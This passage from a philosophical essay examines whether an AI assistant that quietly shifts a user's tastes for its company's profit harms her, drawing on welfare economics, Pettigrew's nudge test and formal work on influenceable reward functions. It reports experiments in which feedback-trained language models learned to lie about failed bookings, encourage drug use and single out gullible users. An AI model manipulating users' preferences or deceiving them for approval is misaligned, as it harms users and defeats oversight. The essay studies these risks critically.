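Sunstein thinks behavioral economics deals almost entirely with mistakes about means. Mara's assistant changed her ends, at least on one description of them. If her goal was to hear jazz, the assistant replaced it with one that was easier to meet. If her goal was a pleasant evening, jazz and background music were both means to it, and the assistant found her a better means.

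This ambiguity is a problem for the economist Douglas Bernheim, who thinks outsiders should defer to people's judgments about what they want for its own sake but may correct their judgments about how to get it. Sunstein replies that almost any choice can go in either category, depending on how abstractly one describes the goal.

A company that can change preferences can satisfy its customers either by supplying what they want or by getting them to want what it supplies. On the actual-preference theory, neither is better, and in Mara's case changing the preference was cheaper. Her satisfaction is not an independent check on what the company did, because the company shaped the preference it then satisfied.

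Economists who study inconsistent choices have often looked for a standard in the preferences a person would reveal if she were free of ignorance and bias. Critics call this preference purification. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that it makes sense for mistakes of fact. In *Hamlet*, for example, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing that it is poisoned. Drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences, once her false belief is corrected.

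Hausman contrasts Gertrude with a friend, a borderline diabetic on a diet, who takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. The friend knew what was in the mousse and what it might do to her. An economist can call her choice a mistake by her own standard only by deciding that her preference the next morning, rather than her preference at the table, was really hers.

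Hausman also doubts that purified preferences exist. Behavioral economists have found that people often make up their preferences when they face a choice, so a pension plan's default setting can help produce the preference for joining it. An economist who "purifies" such a preference invents a ranking and attributes it to someone. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had accused Thaler and Sunstein of assuming a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each person. Hausman defended Thaler and Sunstein in 2016, but by 2022 he thought the critics were right.

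Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents a similar problem as a dilemma. If the hidden preferences are actual states of mind, everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against her own better judgment, which is psychologically unrealistic. If they are only what a person would prefer in ideal conditions, they may not be hers in any useful sense. For example, someone who had all the information in the world might have no wish to read, but that is a poor guide to whether a person who knows much less wants to. In Mara's case, there may also be no error for purification to remove, because she need not have been misinformed about jazz in January or about background music in December.

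Thoma defends an approach by Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that does not rely on hidden preferences. An economist using it first sets aside clear mistakes, such as a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoiding mince pie because she thinks it contains meat. Among the rest, one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. Mara would have picked jazz before her months with the assistant and background music after them, so on this approach there is no answer to which is better for her. That seems more honest than favoring her choice at one time over her choice at the other, but it leaves a regulator unable to show a welfare loss.

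Sunstein proposes a presumption that each person is the best judge of her own welfare, provided she is sufficiently informed and free of bias. To apply it, he would ask what people choose when they know the facts, when they choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are free of biases such as short-sightedness, and when they consider everything relevant. Mara would have met all these conditions and chosen jazz in January, but she could also meet them in December and choose background music. Officials may set the presumption aside when people's choices lead to objectively bad lives, but choosing background music is unlikely to make Mara's life objectively bad.

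Hausman avoids this problem in some cases by relying on generalizations about what is good for most people, for example that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good, and that mousse has no other important advantage. These generalizations can justify a cafeteria's putting the fruit where people will see it first, since anyone who wants mousse can still take it, but he thinks they are a questionable basis for coercion. They help here because the assistant did not produce them. They would support mild measures against late-night chatbot sessions, because most people do worse without sleep, but no comparable generalization favors jazz.

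### Putting autonomy inside welfare

Philosophers who count autonomy as part of welfare could say that Mara has lost welfare. L. W. Sumner, for example, identifies welfare with authentic happiness, which requires that a person be satisfied with her life and that her satisfaction be informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) explains and criticizes this theory.

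Sumner adds the information requirement to deal with cases like the deceived businessman, who dies content because he does not know that his wife cheated on him and his partner was embezzling from the firm. On this account, a person's satisfaction is informed if no further information would change her assessment of her life. Sumner thinks there is no right answer to how someone should reassess her life when she learns the truth. Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Mara's case illustrates the worry, since whether she passes the information test depends on whether she would be indifferent or appalled on learning what the assistant did.

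The autonomy requirement seems more likely to help. Sumner distrusts the satisfaction that a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife reports, because he suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. In his view they "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all". Mara did have that opportunity, but an assistant later changed her taste to a company's advantage without telling her. Whether this is enough like indoctrination to disqualify her happiness depends on what autonomy is, and Petersen notes that Sumner does not give a full account of it. Judging whether Mara's welfare has fallen therefore requires first deciding whether she formed her taste autonomously, which is the same question that the autonomy-based justification raises.

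Making authenticity a strict condition of welfare also has odd results. Petersen imagines a robber who terrifies a woman by pointing a toy gun at her. She is afraid only because of a false belief, so on Sumner's theory one cannot say that her welfare was negative at the time. Petersen directs this example at the information requirement, but a similar one works against the autonomy requirement. If an assistant manipulated someone into despising a life she used to enjoy, her misery would not be autonomous, and on a strict reading it would not count as bad for her, which is a serious flaw in a theory meant to explain what is wrong with manipulation.

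A milder version counts inauthentic happiness, but for less than authentic happiness. Petersen points out that Sumner would then have to give up the claim that information and autonomy are necessary for welfare. On this version, Mara's extra enjoyment is worth less than it seems, and whether she is worse off overall depends on the size of the discount. Setting the discount requires a judgment about how much autonomy matters compared with enjoyment, which the facts about her evenings can't settle.

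Connie Rosati's *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006) starts from a practical task that people face as beings with a capacity for autonomy. They have more desires than they can satisfy, partly for lack of money but mainly because each has a single life of limited length, and some pursuits become impossible with age. This suggests that shaping could harm people even if they feel fine, because time spent on one taste is not available for another. Mara's year of music is a small matter, but a student whose assistant gradually turns her from medicine toward something easier may find at forty that she cannot go back. Losing valuable options makes her worse off, whoever causes it. The further complaint that she should have been the one to decide is about autonomy.

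The philosopher James Griffin includes autonomy on a list of things that make a human life go better. In a passage that Qizilbash quotes, he writes that he would not let someone else take charge of his life even if he kept making a mess of it and the other person could do better. Mara may have lost some autonomy and gained some enjoyment, and on a list like Griffin's both changes would affect her welfare. But autonomy is also a reason against letting regulators overrule people for their own good.

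Sunstein describes a "thin" version of the argument from autonomy, in which freedom of choice matters because people dislike having others override their choices. Their frustration counts as a loss of welfare like any other. This version needs no theory of how preferences should form, but it does not cover Mara's case either, because she will feel no frustration unless she finds out.

If autonomy is one component of welfare, a large enough gain in enjoyment can outweigh it, and the company's conduct matters only through its effect on how well Mara's life goes. But people who object to such an assistant on grounds of autonomy often mean that the company wronged her. Whether autonomy is part of welfare or a separate value, a critic needs an account of autonomy to show that Mara has lost any. The critic can use a theory like Sumner's to describe her loss as a loss of welfare, but cannot establish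 that loss without the autonomy argument.

### Whether users and markets will correct the harm

Users may switch away from an assistant that makes them worse off, or turn off the feature responsible, but competition can also reward companies for exploiting their customers. Sunstein accepts that markets often protect people from their own mistakes. Companies that hide expensive features may lose customers, and other companies sell apps that help with self-control. But a company that refuses to profit from customers' errors may fall behind rivals that do. He cites contracts for cell phones, credit cards and mortgages as examples of such exploitation.

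Whether markets correct these harms depends a good deal on whether customers notice them. Someone whose new refrigerator does not get cold will know within a day. Users of an assistant may never know that it has misled them, and participants in the conspiracy experiments sometimes rated the misleading model higher. If companies compete for ratings like these, competition may make the harm worse. The claim that markets will fail is therefore more plausible for harms that feel like good service than for flaws that merely annoy users.

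Changed tastes are harder to assess. Customers discipline a company by leaving when they are dissatisfied, and Mara is satisfied. We cannot conclude from her loyalty that the market has worked, because a company can keep its customers whether it adapts its product to them or them to its product. But it is also too early to call this a market failure, because on most of the theories above, nobody has yet shown that there is a harm to correct.

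### The welfarist case against limits

A limit may do more harm than good even where the shaping is harmful. Sunstein collects five objections to paternalism that appeal only to welfare. People know better than officials what they enjoy. Rules can freeze competition that would have led to better products. People who are kept from making mistakes can't learn from them. People's tastes and circumstances differ, so a single rule may suit few of them. Finally, officials respond to lobbying and make the same errors as everyone else. Sunstein has products such as cars and refrigerators in mind, but the objections apply to assistants too.

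Rules about what an assistant recommends face a serious problem because users differ. Suppose a law required a fifth of all music selections to fall outside the listener's habits. A curious listener might welcome this, but a father who plays the same lullabies every night would not. Sunstein suggests that personalized default rules could ease the problem. Officials or companies would use each person's past choices to set the default that suits her. This approach is circular for a preference-shaping assistant, because the assistant has already influenced those choices. For example, a default based on Mara's December records would give her more background music.

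The argument from learning is sound when people can tell that something has gone wrong. After an assistant recommends a bad restaurant, the diner trusts it a little less, and a law against bad restaurant recommendations would do little good. People are much less likely to learn from a slow change that they do not notice. A rule requiring the company to disclose such changes would give them more to learn from. Sunstein notes that, for similar reasons, people who value learning may prefer that officials ask users to choose instead of setting a default for them.

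Regulators' own errors are harder to guard against. Sunstein expects officials to give too much weight to recent and memorable events, so one terrible story about a chatbot could lead to a rule that does little for ordinary users. Established companies might also lobby for requirements that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Sunstein thinks careful cost-benefit analysis offers some protection, but any estimate of the benefits of limiting taste-shaping depends on the standard of welfare that Mara's case puts in doubt.

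Some shaping also does people good. Sunstein mentions an enthusiastic meat-eater who comes to love salad and despise meat. An assistant might cause such a change by suggesting one good salad a week, and a man with heart trouble could become healthier while enjoying his meals as much as before. Good teachers also change people's tastes, and their students are often grateful. A ban on changing tastes would prevent these benefits along with the harms, so a welfare-based limit has to target the shaping that leaves people worse off. Regulators can identify that shaping fairly well when it leads to overspending or lost sleep, but they can hardly do so when it changes someone's taste in music.

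Sunstein does not think the objections amount to a general case against regulation, partly because no way of presenting a choice is neutral. He also cites evidence that cigarette taxes make smokers happier, even though the taxes raise the price of something they choose to buy. In his view, whether to interfere depends on how often people and officials err and how much damage each kind of error does. He usually favors mild measures such as disclosure, warnings and defaults, because people can ignore a mistaken warning more easily than a mistaken ban. But these measures may achieve little, as the warning and the "Sponsored" labels did in the book experiment.

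The objections have less force against limits that don't override users' own decisions. In Sunstein's definition, paternalism involves officials who doubt that people's choices will promote their welfare and therefore try to change those choices. Mara never chose the drift toward background music, so a rule that stopped her assistant from favoring tracks because they cost the company less would not overrule her, and she could still ask for background music. Taking a companion chatbot away from someone who has asked to keep it would overrule that person's decision, and a regulator who proposed it would need much better evidence that the chatbot makes them worse off.

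## Whose approval counts when an assistant has changed the user

A regulator who cannot tell whether Mara's new taste is good for her could let Mara judge. Thaler and Sunstein proposed roughly this test for nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice looks without removing any options. In *Nudge* (2008), they wrote that the aim should be to make people better off, "as judged by themselves". Mara's assistant resembles a nudge, since she could still play anything in the catalogue. The company wanted to save money rather than help her, but a self-interested influence can pass the test because the test depends on how the influence turns out for the person.

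### What the "as judged by themselves" test asks

An influence passes the test if the people influenced would, on reflection, judge themselves better off for it. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) specifies that the person reflects after the influence has taken effect. She has as much time as she needs, all the relevant evidence and unlimited powers of reasoning, and she is free of temptation, inertia and other irrationality. Whoever plans the influence works out what she would answer without having to ask her, so even an influence she never learns about can pass.

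These conditions usually rule out lies, because the person would learn the truth before answering. But applying the test requires deciding which ways of thinking are irrational, and experts disagree about that. Pettigrew gives the example of a worker who pays £140 a month into a pension and would pay £200 if nudged. She cares much less about her retired self than about her present one. If that attitude is irrational, the idealized worker doesn't share it and welcomes the nudge, but if it is reasonable, she objects. Pettigrew thinks planners should nearly always use the person's own account of rationality, because a liberal government should tolerate disagreement about how to reason as well as about how to live.

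The answer can also depend on whether the user is asked about the choice or the nudge. Someone who wants to direct her own life, mistakes included, may be glad that she ate a salad and still resent the person who arranged it. Pettigrew would therefore ask whether she is glad of both. Mara is content with background music, but she might not be glad that an assistant led her to it for its owner's profit. To keep the case hard, we can suppose that she would not mind and would say it had saved her the trouble of choosing, so that her assistant passes the test for both the choice and the nudge.

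How much the test settles depends on what the person wanted beforehand. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) thinks most cases are easy because the person already had a goal and the nudge helped her reach it. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Sunstein puts self-control problems in a separate category. His example there is Ted, who has been trying to quit smoking and succeeds when graphic pictures of diseased smokers appear on the packets. Both men wanted the result before the nudge and are glad of it afterward.

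Sunstein's remaining category covers people who would be content with more than one outcome, or whose preferences the nudge produced. Mary, for example, prefers her default health plan, which is cheap and has limited coverage, but she would have preferred the expensive plan with broad coverage if that had been the default. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie lunches and knows what is in them. After her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front of the cafeteria, she starts choosing them and likes them a lot.

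Mara's case is closest to Gretchen's, since neither was making a mistake. Sunstein accepts that the test does not select a single outcome in such cases. It still excludes some outcomes. For example, the redesigned cafeteria would have failed the test if Gretchen had disliked the salad. To choose among the rest, he sees "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis". Another option is to look at what informed people choose when they choose actively. Both methods have the same problem with Mara's case as the theories of welfare did. Sunstein himself is not entirely comfortable with this kind of approval, and he recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero comes to love Big Brother.

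### Sugden's criticism and Sunstein's answer

Sunstein was replying to a 2016 essay in which Robert Sugden asked whether people really want nudges toward healthy lifestyles. Sugden saw two ways to read the test. In the first, it could cover people who admit to a self-control problem. He agreed that the test works for them but guessed that few people would admit to one. In the second, it could appeal to latent preferences, the purified preferences that he had already criticized with Infante and Lecouteux. He called this second reading "straightforwardly paternalistic" and pointed out that a cafeteria's layout can affect even people who are making no error.

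Sunstein answered the empirical point by asking about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control. Seventy percent agreed, and 22 percent disagreed. He calls the survey preliminary, and it probably overstates his case, because the question began by mentioning that many people believe they have such an issue. Only 15 percent agreed strongly, and people who admit to some weakness may not want a government or a company to do something about it. Sunstein has better evidence from surveys in several countries, where large majorities supported nudges toward healthier living.

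On paternalism, Sunstein replied that Sugden had mistaken the purpose of the test. He and Thaler accept that nudging is a mild form of paternalism, and they meant the test to restrain paternalists by holding them to people's own goals. This is a fair answer for Luke and Ted, who had goals that the nudge could serve, but it is less useful for Gretchen and Mara, whose goals changed. In their cases, Sunstein's and Sugden's positions are similar. Sugden would say that there is no latent preference to discover, while Sunstein says that the test leaves several options open. Mara would also have little to complain about under Sugden's own standard, the range of opportunities people have, since the catalogue stayed open to her all year.

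### When the influence creates the approval

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which change what a person values. In a 2019 paper, Paul and Sunstein raised the concern that the test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge leads to such an experience. Pettigrew illustrates the problem with a case he calls Happy Parent. A man without children is deciding whether to adopt. He slightly prefers to stay as he is, with time for his friends and his volunteering, but he knows from talking to parents that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer that life. If the government nudges him into adopting and he is sincerely glad afterward, the nudge passes the test. Yet the government pushed him toward the option he liked less at the time, and he approves only because adopting changed his preferences.

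The philosopher Elizabeth Harman had already found a similar fault in reasoning of the form "I'll be glad I did it". Pettigrew adapts one of the examples. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child will not face this risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not exchange that child for any other. She will be truly glad she conceived when she did, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

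In a later article, *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) describe the difficulty as indeterminacy. People facing a life-changing decision may be happy whichever way it goes, so the test offers no unique answer. Paul and Sunstein think welfarist criteria may provide one, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

Both difficulties arise for Mara. Her assistant passes the test although in January she would not have wanted the change. It might instead have led her to choral music or country, and it would still have passed as long as she came to like the result. A company that can instill any of several tastes can therefore choose the most profitable one and still have her approval, so the test restricts the company only when its influence fails to gain that approval.

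In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) object that relying on approval after the fact permits stronger paternalism than Thaler and Sunstein intended. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the theory that large plates create a visual illusion that leads people to take too much. Customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But plate size may also signal how much is proper to eat, in which case the small plates introduced a social pressure instead of removing an illusion. Nobody had shown that the customers were making an error or that they wanted to eat less, so their satisfaction was not enough to tell which explanation was right.

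Fabian and Dold propose an alternative standard, "agentic" preferences, which people reach by trying out a way of life, noticing how it feels and adjusting. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may learn that research on the ground suits her better. Mara's listening also involved choice, feedback and adjustment, but the assistant did most of the adjusting. It is also uncertain how far the proposal applies to her. Fabian and Dold say their theory offers little insight into why people choose one brand of butter over another, and a taste in music may be more like a preference for a brand of butter than a choice of career.

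### Pettigrew's repair

An obvious improvement is to require the person's approval both before and after the influence. The nudge in Happy Parent fails this test because the man would say no beforehand, and Mara's assistant fails it too. Pettigrew thinks the test is on the right track but uses another case, Unhappy Parent, to show that it goes wrong if people answer simply by their preferences at the time. The numbers are how much the person values each life from the standpoint of each row.

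| Unhappy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

Parenthood ranks higher in every row, so this man would welcome a nudge to adopt, both before and after adopting. But adopting would take him from valuing his life highly to hardly valuing it. If he stayed child-free, he would value his life at 120 and have a slight regret. Most people would say he should stay child-free and that nobody should nudge him to adopt.

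Pettigrew calls the numbers in the table local utilities. A local utility measures how much a person, at one time in her life, values an entire possible history. He argues that nobody should decide by the local utilities of the moment, because the present self chooses on behalf of all the selves that make up a person. She should use global utilities, which are weighted averages:

G(outcome) = w₁u₁(outcome) + w₂u₂(outcome) + …

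Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the local utilities her successive selves would have if that outcome came about, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. Under his revised test, an influence is legitimate if her global utilities favor it both before and after it.

In Pettigrew's view, the weights are partly up to her. She should give every self some weight, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might find the values of her meat-eating past self. She may owe more weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to a future self whom the decision will especially affect. Beyond that, she is free to favor her present self, much as people are free to favor their families over strangers.

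Suppose the man in Unhappy Parent gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self and a quarter to his future self. Adopting then has a global utility of ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, compared with 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails the revised test, as it should. Something similar may be true of a companion chatbot that its user wants more and enjoys less. She may prefer it to her friends at every stage, but the revised test can count the decline in the value of her evenings.

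Happy Parent comes out differently.

| Happy Parent | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After not adopting | 12 | 8 |

With the same weights, adopting has a global utility of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, against 12 for staying child-free. After adopting, the man will still favor parenthood if he gives his new self more weight than his old one. The nudge therefore passes the revised test, even though Happy Parent was the case that made the original test look too permissive. Pettigrew accepts this result. He argues that the man ought to use global utilities in his own decision, so the government is steering him toward what he would choose if he took all his selves into account.

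### Mara in the first table

Now put Mara's tastes in place of the two lives in Happy Parent.

| Mara | Jazz | Background music |
|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 8 |
| December, with the shaping | 4 | 128 |
| December, without the shaping | 12 | 8 |

Let *w* be the share of the weight that the January Mara gives to herself, with the rest going to the December Mara. The global utility of the shaped year is then

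8*w* + 128(1 − *w*) = 128 − 120*w*

A year without the shaping is worth 12 to her whatever the weights, because her taste would not have changed. The shaping passes the earlier half of the test if 128 − 120*w* is greater than 12, so *w* must be less than 116/120, or about 97 percent, a condition that holds even if she favors her present self by twenty to one.

For the later half, let *v* be the share of the weight that the December Mara gives to her own present values. The shaped year is worth 128*v* + 8(1 − *v*) = 8 + 120*v* to her, which is greater than 12 whenever *v* is more than 1/30, or about 3 percent. She would have to disregard her present values almost completely to reject the influence. Both halves of the test therefore depend on whether the December Mara gets more than a thirtieth of the weight.

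The 4 in the table is not used in the calculation, because Pettigrew judges each outcome by the selves who would live through it, and the Mara who rates jazz at 4 would not exist without the shaping. An assistant could pass this test by making her adore background music, but making her despise jazz would not help.

The figure of 128 is more plausible for love of a child than for a liking for background music. If the December Mara rated her new music at 14, only a little above what jazz was worth to her in January, the shaped year would be worth 14 − 6*w*. That is greater than 12 only if *w* is below a third, so anyone who favors her present self would reject the influence. The revised test therefore does protect a person's present self against modest changes.

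That protection weakens as the new satisfaction grows. If *S* is how highly the December Mara values her new music, the influence passes the earlier half when

*S* > (12 − 8*w*) / (1 − *w*)

If the January self gets 75 percent of the weight, *S* has to exceed 24. At 90 percent it has to exceed 48, and at 99 percent, 408. At any weight below 100 percent, some level of satisfaction is high enough to pass. Mara cannot set her later self's weight to zero, because there is nothing abhorrent about enjoying background music. She may even have to give that self extra weight, since the December Mara will live with the result. An assistant that could make people intensely satisfied would therefore pass the revised test almost regardless of how it changed them.

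Someone might accept this conclusion. If Mara would be ten times as happy, her January self could be foolish to refuse, and people choose parenthood or religious life partly because they expect it to change them. But those people choose to be changed, whereas the assistant never asked Mara. Adding up the values of different selves also requires a common scale for January's 12 and December's 128, and her preferences alone do not provide one.

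A planner also needs to know a lot to apply the test. She has to infer the person's weights from what that person says, what they have chosen before, and what similar people say and do. Many people have never considered how much they care about their future selves. For them, Pettigrew requires strong evidence that they would set the weights in a way that favors the influence. A company with years of someone's conversations might be better placed than a government to gather this evidence, but it would also have a commercial interest in the result.

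Pettigrew adds a limit for someone who has not set her weights but would set them against the influence. He thinks a government would be wrong to nudge her, even if she would endorse her new values afterward, because governments should not have the power to shape their citizens' ends, just as they should not put party propaganda in schools. He suggests that this may apply to any "actor with very significant power over my life". The maker of a widely used assistant could well be such an actor. Because the objection is about who does the shaping, it would hold however much Mara enjoyed the result.

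### A formal version of the problem

Engineers face a similar choice when they decide what an AI system should maximize. They often describe its task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward. If *R* represents what the user wants, this setup assumes that her wants stay the same.

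Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set Θ of cognitive states, each of which includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. There is a separate reward function *R*_θ for each cognitive state θ. The transition function now covers changes in the person as well as in the world:

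T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The system's action can change the standard by which the user judges that action. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reward function the user could come to have. In such cases, someone has to decide whose evaluations count.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He rates being shown the theories at −100 in his natural state and +100 once influenced. They give another example with identical mathematics, in which a person in the natural state rates doing nothing at 10 a step. These values give the following running totals over three steps.

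| Total after | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing Bob every time | −100 | 0 | +100 |
| Doing nothing | 10 | 20 | 30 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead will leave Bob alone. With three steps or more, it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. This way of counting, in which Bob rates each step as he is at that moment, is called real-time reward. The alternatives are to have his initial self rate every step, or his final self. The three standards give these totals for three steps, if Bob starts in his natural state:

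| Who rates the steps | Influencing every time | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Initial self | −300 | +30 |
| The self at each step (real-time) | +100 | +30 |
| Final self | +300 | +30 |

Final reward is close to the original "as judged by themselves" test, but without the idealized reflection. It gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because the new Bob approves even of the step the old Bob objected to. After a single step, influencing Bob scores 100 and not influencing him scores 10.

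Real-time reward scores each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, so a self who lasts longer counts for more. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the influence is permanent, a system that plans far enough ahead will always influence the person if her average reward afterward is higher than the best average she could have without it. A slight improvement is therefore enough if it lasts, whereas in Pettigrew's calculation the later satisfaction had to be intense to outweigh a strong preference for the present self.

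Initial reward protects Bob as he is now, and it would have kept Mara's assistant from changing her taste. But the result depends on when someone first measures the user's preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A company that recorded Mara's tastes in December and treated them as her starting point would be preserving the changes its assistant had already made.

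Optimizing for initial reward can even change the person it is supposed to protect. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there after he has come to hate it.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which a policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the system then picks one that no other improves on for some selves without being worse for others. The natural Bob's objection rules out the conspiracy theories, and the January Mara's rules out the drift toward background music. Unfortunately, the rule also forbids much else. In the example with the same mathematics as Bob's, an AI trainer could nudge Diana to exercise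 while she is lying tired on the couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she does once she is energized. Tired Diana's objection is enough to stop the trainer. By December, the rule would also stop an assistant from leading Mara back to jazz, since her new self would object.

Bob and Diana have the same possible states, actions, transitions and rewards. Many people think the system should leave Bob alone, and at least some think the trainer should nudge Diana. No formula that uses only those four elements can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only option. They conclude that designers cannot avoid judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Measuring Mara's satisfaction more precisely is therefore unlikely to settle her case, because the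 measurements leave out how the change came about and what sort of change it was.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the example misstates Bob's preferences, because if he truly dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his objection should be worth much more than 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could raise his own number in response, and so on without end. The dispute depends heavily on whether one self's ratings can be compared with another's, which Pettigrew's sums also require. If we accept the numbers, though, the revised test can still separate Bob from Mara. It treats Bob as one self before the change and another after. With three-quarters of the weight on the earlier self, three steps of influence are worth ¾ × (−300) + ¼ × 300 = −150, against 30 for doing nothing. Bob's conversion fails the test because he objects strongly at first, while Mara's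 passes because she objects only mildly.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans does not solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead will not convert Bob under real-time reward, but it may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning. But planning further ahead could make it worthwhile for the system to addict users, because addiction takes time to produce reward.

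### What models learn from users' approval

These objectives resemble methods already in use. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) usually adds up clicks or other engagement as they occur. That is roughly real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished responses, which is closer to final reward. Both methods create an incentive to change the person who gives the score, since that is one way to raise it, even though the developer may have no wish to change anyone.

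Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models would act on such an incentive. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, retraining it after each round of conversations. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of getting good ratings.

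The model learned different behaviors in different settings. When users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, it encouraged them. When a booking tool failed, users gave bad ratings if they were told about the error, so the model told them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions.

The setting closest to shaping preferences involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. As in Happy Parent, the model was rewarded for approval that its own influence had produced. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic.

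Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users willing to reward this. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognize them and encouraged only them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average satisfaction would not reveal this, and the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before.

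The remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but otherwise made little difference, even when they were three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

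A thumbs-up is a much cruder standard than the "as judged by themselves" test, because people often approve of real assistants that mislead them. The customer with the imaginary booking would withdraw approval on learning the truth, so that lie would fail the test. Better-informed ratings would therefore reduce the incentive to mislead users, but not the incentive to change their tastes, because a user like Mara could know everything and still approve.

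The experiment is better evidence about incentives than about how often current assistants behave this way. Williams and colleagues chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they had no real users. They found similar behavior in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those are also weak by current standards. Most of the harmful behavior they observed was flattery or deception within one or two exchanges, which is quite different from a year of gradually easier music. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behavior than the short version.

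## What autonomy requires of the way a preference is formed

Mara is satisfied with her new taste, but her assistant may still have done something objectionable, so a critic has to explain what was wrong with the way her taste changed. The usual complaint is that the new taste isn't really hers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a similar idea when it describes rational persuasion as honest, rational argument that leads people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell legitimate influence from harmful manipulation. Philosophers have several theories of what makes a preference a person's own, and Mara's new taste counts as her own under some of them but not others.

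### Endorsement

According to the simplest theories, autonomy depends on how a person's preferences fit together at one time. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are set apart by their second-order desires, which are higher-order preferences about first-order desires such as wanting a drug. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. In his best-known example, an addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. If he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he has not made his own. A second addict, who is glad of his addiction, acts on a desire that is his own, although he could not have resisted it.

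Gerald Dworkin used the same structure to define autonomy. As the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) reports in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Dworkin defines it as people's second-order capacity "to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences, desires, wishes" and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Because the definition requires only a capacity, someone can be autonomous about a preference she has never examined.

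Mara passes both tests in December. She likes background music, approves of liking it, and could reconsider if she wished. In January she might have failed Frankfurt's test, if she wanted to be a person who listens to difficult music. But an assistant can change that higher-order preference too. Suppose it often adds a friendly remark that nobody needs homework after a day at work, and she gradually comes to find her old listening pretentious. The same influence has now changed both her taste and her approval of it, and under an endorsement theory the taste is fully her own. A preference therefore passes the test more easily when the influence behind it is more thorough. If the assistant had changed only her taste, she would have felt a conflict and might have asked what had happened.

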